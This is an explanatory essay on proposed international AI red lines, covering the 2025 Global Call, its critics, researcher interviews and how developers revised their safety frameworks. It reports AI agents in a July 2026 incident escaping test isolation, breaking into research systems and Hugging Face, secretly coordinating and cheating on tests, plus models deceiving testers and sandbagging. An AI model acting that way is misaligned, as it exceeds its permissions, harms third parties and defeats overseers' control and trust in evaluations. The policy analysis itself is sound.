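# International AI red lines: the objections and the replies

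## What are international AI red lines, and who disputes them?

An international AI red line is a joint prohibition by states on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence they consider too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Proposed red lines include bans on letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons and on AI systems that can copy themselves without human permission. The idea became a political campaign on 22 September 2025, when more than 200 prominent people signed an open letter, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. Critics disagree about whether the campaign asks for far too much or almost nothing.

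### How a red line differs from ordinary regulation

Regulators usually weigh risks against benefits case by case. They approve a drug with serious side effects if it cures something worse, and they let manufacturers sell cars knowing that some buyers will die in them. With a red line, governments do this weighing only once, when they draw the line. After that, nobody gets an exemption by showing that a forbidden system would be useful.

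*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this way of thinking to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which rest on the view that some risks are intolerable at any level. Its example from AI law is the European Union's AI Act, which bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk". The paper also cites California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they mitigate them. Catastrophic risks are those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These figures are a threshold, meaning a measured level at which a rule begins to apply. The paper describes both laws as part of a shift towards red lines, but this uses the term loosely, because only the European law, of the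 provisions it describes, forbids a kind of AI.

Ideally a red line is also a bright line: a rule whose breach anyone can recognise without weighing costs and benefits case by case. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight co-authors proposed three tests in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). The prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable, a violation should be a severe harm that society plainly condemns, and the rule should hold across places, contexts and times. They then concede that some of their own candidates fail. Whether a chatbot has "advised" someone on weapons of mass destruction, for instance, depends on what the user already knew and intended. (Critics expect governments and companies to exploit that sort of vagueness later.)

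### Uses and behaviours

The FAQ on the Global Call's website divides its examples of red lines into two groups. One group, use red lines, restricts what people or states do with AI. Examples include bans on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI systems and on using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, in which an authority rates people's conduct and treats them accordingly.

A behaviour red line restricts what an AI system itself does or can do. One example in the FAQ would prohibit developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another, the "termination principle", would prohibit developing systems that cannot be shut down immediately if people lose meaningful control of them.

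A use red line and a behaviour red line can cover the same subject. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by proponents on the OECD's AI policy site, gives surveillance as an example. A use red line allows a system capable of surveillance to exist but forbids anyone to use it to watch a public square. A behaviour red line requires the developer to build a system that will not watch the square even if a user asks it to or tries to trick it.

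Red lines on use and red lines on behaviour would be enforced differently. In the World Economic Forum article, Russell and his co-authors expect governments to enforce red lines on use mostly after a violation, with penalties, as they do with other limits on human conduct. For red lines on behaviour, they would add design requirements before release. The OECD post argues that fines cannot deter a failure that ends in an irreversible loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. The developer would therefore have to prove in advance that its system stays within the line, and the post concedes that developers of many current language models probably could not. Strictly applied, a red line on behaviour could keep existing products off the market, whereas a ban on social scoring would not stop a company from selling a chatbot.

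The sources don't sort red lines into uses and behaviours consistently. The FAQ lists posing as a human among the uses, while the World Economic Forum article lists it among the behaviours. The wording of the red lines also differs. Russell and his co-authors would forbid a system to copy itself, while the FAQ version covers any system *capable* of doing so without authorisation, even if it never has.

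### What the Global Call asks for

The short letter opens with a list of dangers that includes engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children, and then turns to AI systems that have already behaved deceptively while people give them more autonomy. It ends with a request for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" that would be operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms, by the end of 2026.

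Three organisations ran the launch: CeSIA, a Paris non-profit that works on major AI risks; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI; and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the letter at the United Nations in New York. According to the launch press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), 70 organisations backed the letter, and its individual signatories included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The campaign now lists more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations.

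The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reports that scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the call for red lines. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes that the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI did not. Signatories from China include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI developer Z.ai.

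The letter does not contain an actual red line. The organisers say this is because scientists and diplomats have to work out the definitions together, and the campaign should not endorse particular ones in advance. They probably also wanted to build a broad coalition, since a list of specific bans would have given each signatory something to object to. In the comments on the launch post, *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, an organiser explains that the team left out the word "extinction" because most heads of state and organisations would not have signed a text centred on it.

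At least some scientists have agreed on more specific red lines. In 2024, Chinese and Western researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which names autonomous replication or improvement as a line. Transformer lists power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) among the others, and reports that many of the same people signed both texts.

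The broader coalition makes it hard to tell from a signature on the Global Call which prohibitions the signatory wants. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems. The cognitive scientist Marcus explained in *AI red lines* that he signed although he could not fully endorse the word "soon" and had a different view of what current models are doing.

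### What kind of agreement?

"Agreement" can mean several things in international politics, and much of the argument over red lines depends on which meaning people have in mind.

A treaty legally binds a state once the state has ratified it. The government must then make its laws and conduct comply, and the other parties can treat a breach as a violation of international law. A treaty usually affects companies through national legislation. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding treaty on the subject. Legal force alone does not provide verification (checking that other parties are keeping the agreement) or enforcement (consequences for a detected breach), so negotiators have to write those in separately.

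A political declaration states what governments intend to do but creates no legal duty. A government that goes back on one damages its reputation and faces diplomatic embarrassment. There have been several on AI this autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission want mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed it. In the declaration, developers promise fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training, which comes close to the termination principle. But it does not forbid anyone to build a system without such a mechanism, and developers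 promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets them balance evaluation against other considerations.

A voluntary commitment is a promise, usually by a company, about its own conduct. Unless a law or contract makes it binding, whoever made it can change it. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 16 developers promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable, with each company choosing its own. A more recent example is the White House accord reported in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026), which the headline called "morally binding".

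The Global Call's organisers want a treaty eventually, with national regulators to license and audit AI systems and an international body to verify compliance. Their FAQ sets a lower bar for 2026 than the letter does. By the end of the year, it suggests, either the UN General Assembly could take up a resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a joint statement launching treaty talks. Either would be a political act with no enforcement mechanism behind it. (In late November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) had Secretary-General António Guterres still asking for a global framework on AI risks.)

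### Urgent, feasible, widely supported

Proponents rest their case on three claims, which the Global Call organisers set out in the FAQ.

Supporters argue that red lines are urgent because the harms are severe and possibly irreversible, and because delay leaves fewer technical and political options. They point to models that have deceived their testers, to companies that rate the biological misuse risk of their newest models as medium to high, and to a forecasting exercise in which the median expert expected AI to be able to replicate and spread on the internet by 2027.

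Red lines are feasible because they are the minimum that governments with otherwise opposed interests can accept. Rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders, and the organisers note that the Cold War powers signed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons.

Red lines are widely supported. AI companies acknowledged the need for them at Seoul, and leading American and Chinese scientists have asked for specific ones. The organisers say red lines have wider backing than any other measure among research institutes, think tanks and independent organisations.

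That last claim is true of the concept but much weaker for any particular line. The companies at Seoul did not accept a common limit. The organisers even count the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a foundation, because it calls for better ways to evaluate AI, which states could use to set thresholds. But the plan also says that too many international efforts on AI have promoted "burdensome regulations".

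### The critics and what they want instead

Some critics want no international rules. The Action Plan leans toward this position, and Transformer judged at the launch that American opposition made concrete results unlikely. Republican Senator Ted Cruz said that same month that Congress should "counter excessive foreign regulation" of AI.

Others would accept rules later, once there is better evidence of what they should prohibit. Their view appears in *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, in which The Future Society, one of the campaign's organisers, records a closed session with 76 invited experts in London in December 2025. Several participants complained that industry demands "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts on manipulative AI. But participants also acknowledged that any limit on AI-driven self-improvement would be contentious, because the process is gradual and has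 already begun. Many warned that red lines without technical verification could end up purely symbolic.

A third group wants broader rules for harms that people suffer now. Global Partners Digital, a digital-rights organisation, supports enforceable red lines but objects to versions that put hypothetical catastrophes first. The red lines in GPD (2026) concern biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems that manipulate or exploit people. The organisation wants governments to treat these red lines as part of their human rights obligations.

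Some people want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A commenter on *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates* argued that this red line matters most, since bans on weapons use or self-replication might not restrain a system that surpasses people the way people surpass animals. The organiser replied that a red line on self-improvement would cover the precursors to superintelligence.

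These critics contradict one another, so a reply to one can concede a point to another. If proponents reassure a government worried about innovation that red lines would affect only a handful of extreme cases, anyone who wants superintelligence banned will agree and call that the problem. An international inspectorate would answer the charge that red lines are merely symbolic, but opponents of global rules fear exactly that kind of body. Adding predictive policing to the list would please GPD but lose the signatures of governments that practise it.

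The main objections are these:

- It is too early to ban capabilities that do not yet exist.
- Governments and companies will redefine a red line once it becomes inconvenient.
- A red line without enforcement is a gesture that changes nobody's conduct.
- No outsider can reliably verify what a state or company is doing with AI.
- Prohibiting the worst makes everything short of it look acceptable.
- Red lines against future catastrophe neglect the people AI harms today.
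- They would slow useful innovation, or protect the companies and countries already ahead.
- A few narrow prohibitions are too weak to deal with superintelligence.
- Rival powers will not agree even to a minimum, or will agree only to one that costs them nothing.

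## Is it too early to ban AI capabilities that do not yet exist?

Critics who call red lines premature argue that nobody can precisely define a capability that nobody has seen, and that banning it could block benefits that are just as hard to foresee. They also argue that governments find it hard to undo a rule once they have agreed on it, even if it turns out to be a mistake.

These claims apply mainly to behaviour red lines. Diplomats already know what a nuclear launch order is, so they can forbid machines from giving one without predicting what AI will look like in 2030. They would have more trouble defining a ban on AI that can "significantly" improve itself. The ban could apply when a system writes better training code for its successor, or only when it changes its own workings. The first reading would cover a lot of ordinary software work, and the second would cover almost nothing.

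The benefits are unclear too. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), argues that automated research could help solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If that is right, a ban on automated research might delay safety work that supporters of the ban want. A mistaken ban could also be hard to undo, because changing a treaty usually takes the consent of the other parties, and some may like it for reasons unrelated to safety. A country that trails in AI, for example, gains from a ban that holds back the leader. It could refuse to lift the ban long after the danger had turned out to be imaginary, and the leader could then withdraw only by harming its diplomatic relations.

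### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily because few people depend on it, but nobody knows enough about its effects to choose the right change. By the time the effects are obvious, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

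Critics of early red lines stress how little is known about a technology at the start, and proponents stress how hard it is to control once it is entrenched. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. For AI, that advice doesn't automatically favour waiting, because doing nothing can also be irreversible. A government can repeal a mistaken ban, having lost some years of benefits, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

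### What AI researchers think of red lines

The best evidence on how AI researchers see this trade-off comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026). They invited 182 researchers to talk about AI that automates AI research and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two were at non-profits.

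Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The worry is a feedback loop in which each AI builds a better one, faster than people can follow. Participants disagreed about whether a red line was a good response, even though the interviewers defined one loosely, as a limit that should trigger "a big response by AI developers or governments". Almost all favoured some form of transparency.

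Participants' expectations varied greatly by employer. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path from today's coding assistants to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to remove. But the doubts about red lines that Field and colleagues attribute to individual participants come from two researchers at frontier companies, three who had left such companies and two at non-profits. These people are close to the technology, and they mostly object that red lines are a poor tool.

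One of the three difficulties participants named was specifying the rule. A rule has to refer to something measurable, such as a benchmark score, but the score is only a proxy for the danger. As a forecaster at a non-profit put it, "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. But a rule that forbids "self-improvement" in general might cover a program that makes other software run slightly faster.

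Participants also doubted that anyone could implement a red line. A researcher at a frontier AI company called checking compliance "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

The remaining difficulty was timing. A researcher who had left a frontier company said that early red lines could handicap beneficial development, while late ones would be "useless when you actually need them". This is the Collingridge dilemma again, which the researcher had apparently arrived at independently. Another former employee fairly described both the appeal and the problem of a red line by calling it "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

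A researcher still at a frontier company made the strongest case that a ban would be premature. If governments chose automated AI research as the threshold, the researcher argued, the world might reach it and find that it is "not that big of a deal", and the ban would have stopped useful progress for nothing. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their own research. This would help with the ignorance in Collingridge's dilemma but do less about the entrenchment, since a government could learn from a report that a company was about to do something dangerous and still have no agreed grounds for stopping it.

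The study is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each view is, because the sample was small and not random. Ten of the participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. Field alone developed the categories for analysing the interviews, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts. The interviews also took place before the events of 2026.

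### The cost of waiting

Proponents reply that a government that waits for certainty may no longer be able to act, for example because companies have kept their models secret. In 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. Such a model could speed up its developer's work for months before a regulator heard of it. In 17 of the interviews, participants also feared that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it.

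Warning signs may also come too late. Several AI companies' safety policies rely on precursors, meaning weaker capabilities that should show up in tests before the dangerous one arrives. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that the precursor and the dangerous capability might appear together because the same advance produces both, or that the second might follow the first before the next round of testing. The paper also argues that evaluations cannot reliably predict which specific capabilities future systems will have. Critics can fairly cite this as proof that nobody knows what to ban, but it seems to be a stronger objection to waiting, since a government that plans to ban a capability just before it arrives has to predict it.

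A simple calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Let p be the chance that the capability proves catastrophic, and q the chance that a later ban would still work. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe and C the benefits forgone by banning now, measured in the same units. An early ban costs C for certain. Waiting costs nothing unless the capability proves catastrophic and the later ban fails, so its expected cost is p(1 − q)L. Banning now is better when

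p(1 − q)L > C

Take p = 0.1, q = 0.4, L = 100 and C = 3. The expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6, so the early ban wins by 6 to 3. The result reverses if a later ban is likely enough to work:

| Chance that a later ban works (q) | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of banning now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 3 | Ban now |
| 0.4 | 6 | 3 | Ban now |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
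| 0.9 | 1 | 3 | Wait |

With these numbers, anyone who thinks a later ban has more than a 70% chance of working should wait. They can accept the rest of the proponents' case, including a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and still reasonably oppose a ban today.

The formula overstates the case for an early ban by assuming that the ban would work. If it works only with probability e, the condition becomes p(e − q)L > C. If e is 0.6, the early ban saves only 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2, which is less than C, which is 3, so waiting is better. The case for acting early therefore depends partly on whether states would obey an early ban. The formula also assumes that the ban is permanent, which understates the case for acting early. A ban that expired unless governments renewed it would do less harm if the fear proved groundless, so C would be smaller.

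Anyone can make an early ban look good by choosing a large enough loss, L. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 gives the same answer as a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, and people's estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable. The arithmetic can help two people find where they disagree, but it does not help them judge whether a fear is well founded.

Critics and proponents disagree about whether it is too early for a ban because they imagine different catastrophes. Critics imagine AI improving gradually and in public, so that governments would see small accidents before large ones and have time to write a suitable rule. One frontier-company researcher told Field and colleagues that automated research looked "much more gradual" than the usual all-or-nothing picture. Proponents imagine capabilities that develop inside a company, spread quickly or cannot be taken back.

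Whether a ban is premature also depends on the red line. A government that bans social scoring ten years late can still switch the system off, although people will have suffered in the meantime. But if an AI system has already copied itself onto computers around the world, a ban will restrict what people do without removing the copies. The prematurity objection is therefore much stronger against some red lines than others, and it is close to its weakest against a ban on self-replication.

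### The July 2026 incident

Some things that sounded hypothetical when the Global Call launched in September 2025 have now happened. The clearest case involves AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on models it had tried to isolate from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents, without being told to, got online, broke into parts of the company's research systems and then broke into Hugging Face's. They were largely trying to cheat on the tests by finding the answers elsewhere. The company had meant the agents to work separately, but they found ways to leave each other messages and began to divide up the work. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's customer data and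 products were unaffected.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The agents mostly ran on a research model that the company never intended to release, so a red line that applied only to released products would not have covered them.

Both sides can use the incident to argue about q. Critics can point out that this was the sort of limited accident they expect to come first, and that people reacted quickly. On 20 July OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents, and it announced this the next day. On 23 July two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

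The weeks before that are less reassuring. An agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, but the security alert that led to the discovery came almost eight weeks later, on 19 July. One internal team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what it meant. If a company can miss this in its own tests, a government waiting for a clear signal could easily miss it too, and passing a bill is much harder than introducing one. OpenAI also expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will "soon reach comparable capabilities", and its own security improvements won't restrain those models.

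OpenAI's next step offers a small test of late restrictions. In August it found early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it limited work on Astra to more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work it analysed. But the allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the decline. A late ban on a particular system could likewise shift computing power to other models unless it also covered whatever developers would build instead.

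### How far AI has automated AI research

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* collected the views of eight researchers in 2024, and their predictions for full automation ranged from years to centuries away. Companies have since started to publish measurements.

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. Some of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed. Results also varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that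 the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model.

These numbers describe tasks, and finishing more tasks doesn't necessarily make the whole field move faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR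 found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

AI already speeds up AI research, but it does not yet do that research without people. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and decide which systems to scale up. In September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI.

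A rule made in 2025 against AI that accelerates AI research would by now have caught models that METR considers low-risk, which is a problem for anyone who wanted a broad early ban. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. A researcher at a frontier AI company had warned that the world might pass such a threshold without much happening, and so far that has been right.

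But METR also thought it plausible that the same models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The evaluators could not be certain, even with access to the models and extensive private data. Waiting had produced a great deal of evidence but no clear boundary. Waiting longer may not help much if Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) are right, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

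The Global Call's example of a red line avoids some of this trouble by forbidding only systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". Under that wording, OpenAI could let agents do nearly all its research as long as people had explicitly approved it. The ban would be far less burdensome than critics fear, but it would also allow most of the process that worries proponents.

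### The forecasts so far

The most specific forecast in the FAQ from the Global Call for AI Red Lines is about self-replication. Its median date is 2027, and its earliest date, late 2025, has passed. The July incident is the closest thing to such an event, but OpenAI's timeline of it lists break-ins and stolen credentials, and no model copying itself to another machine. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because the forecast was about what AI would be able to do rather than what it would do, and the median date has not yet arrived.

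The FAQ was vaguer about programming, suggesting that superhuman ability "may soon be possible" and would accelerate AI progress further. METR's estimate supports the claim about acceleration, at least at one company, but the uneven results at OpenAI fall some way short of superhuman ability in all kinds of programming.

AI companies made bolder, dated predictions. Lermen (2026) records that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected an AI "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. In September, OpenAI declared that it had met the intern goal. OpenAI was assessing its own work, and both companies gain from seeming close to a breakthrough, but the date was roughly right.

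If the median forecast for self-replication is also roughly right, an agreement reached at the end of 2026 would come at most a year before the capability. The FAQ's minimum goal for 2026 is only to invite or launch negotiations, so on the campaign's own forecast the treaty would probably come after the capability.

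## Can red lines be redefined once they become inconvenient?

Critics warn that even if governments agree in time, the agreement could fail later because the parties can change what it means. Vague wording lets each government read it in whatever way suits it without having to admit a breach, while precise wording shows companies and governments exactly what to revise when a model they want to build gets close to the limit. A precise measure can also stop working without any revision if developers find another route to the same danger.

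### What vague wording allows

One example of a red line in the FAQ would ban weapons that kill people "without meaningful human control". An officer might approve 40 targets an hour from a list drawn up by software. The officer's government could sincerely report that it complies, while a rival sincerely calls this a breach. They would be disagreeing about what "meaningful" means, which the treaty was supposed to settle.

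A red line can also mean different things under different national laws. One red line in the World Economic Forum article forbids AI systems to discriminate, but Russell and his co-authors acknowledge that the groups the law protects vary widely between countries and contexts. A government could accept that red line and keep its existing definition of discrimination.

Diplomats often use vague words on purpose so that rivals can sign the same text, but the vagueness causes problems later. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes such problems with "pacing", the idea of deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. The idea is popular in Washington and San Francisco, but "no one knows what that means" in practice, so opponents attack proposals nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. Leicht expects policymakers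 to rush into a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

People were asking for better wording well before the Global Call. The 2022 post *Where are the red lines for AI?* asked what a global law against "dangerous AI" should prohibit, and where the boundary lay between harmless systems such as GPT-3 and those that could threaten humanity.

### Habryka and Segerie

Soon after the campaign launched in September 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, put the same question to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA, one of the campaign's organisers. "The central question is what are the lines!" Habryka wrote under the launch post. He also criticised a proposal that AI should never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons.

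Segerie replied that the proposal came from a debate at the UN Security Council and that the campaign had not been advocating it. He agreed that some suggested red lines were useless or even harmful. He said that including a specific line in the letter would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The core team itself was too unsure of the wording, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. He referred Habryka to the examples in the FAQ and said he had run a workshop that day to decide which concrete red lines to prioritise.

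This answer was candid, but it also strengthens the critics' case. If a small team with a shared goal could not settle the wording, governments with opposing goals will find it harder.

Habryka took a red line to be a clear threshold that triggers drastic regulatory action when crossed, and he thought almost none of the FAQ's examples had one. He said AI companies had "arguably already" crossed the line against systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction. People were already using AI for mass surveillance and to impersonate humans. Models kept improving on self-replication benchmarks, and he saw no particular score at which to stop them.

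If AI has already crossed some of the lines, as critics charge, governments have more reason to redefine them. A government that bans something already on sale must either take it off the market or interpret the ban more narrowly, and the narrower interpretation is much easier.

To make his point, Habryka wrote three red lines of his own in the campaign's format. They would prohibit:

- AI systems that threaten the jobs of any substantial fraction of the population
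- AI systems that communicate inaccurate things or that people use for propaganda
- AI systems that take water from nearby communities suffering shortages

He called these "terrible red lines" and said he could not clearly distinguish them from the campaign's. He thought the organisers wanted a fairly narrow set of policies but had described it so loosely that people had signed up to drastically different things. He predicted confusion and conflict once the signatories found out.

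The parody works well against the ban on systems that "facilitate" weapons development, since a search engine arguably does that too. It works much less well against the ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. People may disagree about which other command decisions count as critical, but whether a machine has the authority to order a launch is a yes-or-no question. Habryka's claim allows for this exception, since he said only that *almost* none of the examples were clear.

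Segerie responded with more precise candidates. One would ban the deployment of any system with a non-trivial probability of killing everyone, as judged by experts chosen by an international institution. He took others from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Under one, OpenAI must halt further development if AI speeds up its research so much that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

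The acceleration trigger is concrete but late, because the acceleration has to last for several months before it counts. The rule's earlier trigger, a "superhuman research scientist agent", is vague.

Segerie's main reply was that a threshold can be arbitrary and still work. He said that nuclear and aerospace regulators accept something like a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. "You could have added a zero or removed one," he wrote, but what mattered was having a threshold. He also argued that the treaty could leave the technical details to an expert body, which could update them as the science changed. He accepted that red lines on AI behaviour have a problematic grey area and that negotiating them could be painful.

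His figure is about right for nuclear power. American regulators aim to keep the chance of serious core damage to no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Aviation regulators are much stricter and want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to happen less than once per billion flight hours.

But those thresholds work because people can measure what they limit. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so if each had exactly met the American goal, about two would have suffered serious core damage. At least five have: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Regulators could see from this that some reactors were riskier than the goal allowed. Nobody can make the same check for an AI system that might kill everyone. A developer required to stay below 1 in 10,000 also has a strong incentive to produce an estimate of 1 in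 20,000.

### Why it helps to have an obvious place to stop

Habryka borrowed an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling when he saw no "Schelling threshold" for self-replication. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described asking people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. An option that people converge on without communicating, because each expects the others to choose it, is now called a Schelling point.

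Zero is often a Schelling point in arms control. If two countries have agreed to use no nuclear weapons at all, both know that using one small bomb breaks the agreement. If they had agreed to use no more than seven, either could ask why eight would be so much worse.

Many AI capabilities increase gradually, so a limit on them has no natural stopping point like zero. Suppose a treaty bans models that score above a certain level on a benchmark, and a company's new model slightly exceeds it. The company can argue that the test is noisy, or that a model only a little better than a legal one is hardly dangerous. Each concession makes the next easier to justify, and ten successive increases of 7% almost double the limit.

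Some of those concessions would be reasonable. A commenter on *smokey this is not nam or already over the red line* points out that there is a very large gap between acing a benchmark and posing an existential threat, and that AI progress comes from many small improvements. A limit tied to a benchmark might therefore take effect too early, and a company would then have good reason to ask for a higher one, but companies without good reason would use the same arguments.

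Segerie answered that countries can create a Schelling point where none exists. Countries often do this. For example, many treat the eighteenth birthday as the start of adulthood, although nothing special happens to people that day, and few people try to negotiate a personal exception. The threshold stays in place because everyone knows it and changing it requires a public decision by a legislature. An arbitrary AI limit would be much weaker if the companies it restrained could change it themselves.

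### How companies have revised their own limits

The leading developers have set something like red lines for themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "tripwire" capabilities, which could pose catastrophic risks and so trigger strong, possibly costly safeguards. By December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a fairly detailed framework of this kind, and all three have since changed their frameworks.

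In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model. The company's defences no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already had access to systems that handle the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

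The third version of the policy, in February 2026, dropped the promise to stop unilaterally, and Anthropic began to publish a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the goals that it has "completed or meaningfully modified". One was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic had expressed "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 2027, and it finished in October 2026. Anthropic evidently works towards these goals, but a company that misses a research goal does not have to stop training.

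Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this rule with a requirement that models with "High" capability have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because the old score also took safeguards into account, but "sufficiently" gives the company more room for judgement than a fixed maximum score does.

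In the new framework, OpenAI also said openly that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment and to check first that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Self-replication, which the Global Call's FAQ would prohibit, became less prominent in two of the three frameworks. In 2023 OpenAI treated a model that could survive and replicate with minimal human direction as a reason to halt development. In 2025 it moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics that don't require a halt. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for models able to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". The February 2025 version dropped this threshold and added others for models stealthy enough that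 the company could not rule out their "significantly undermining human control".

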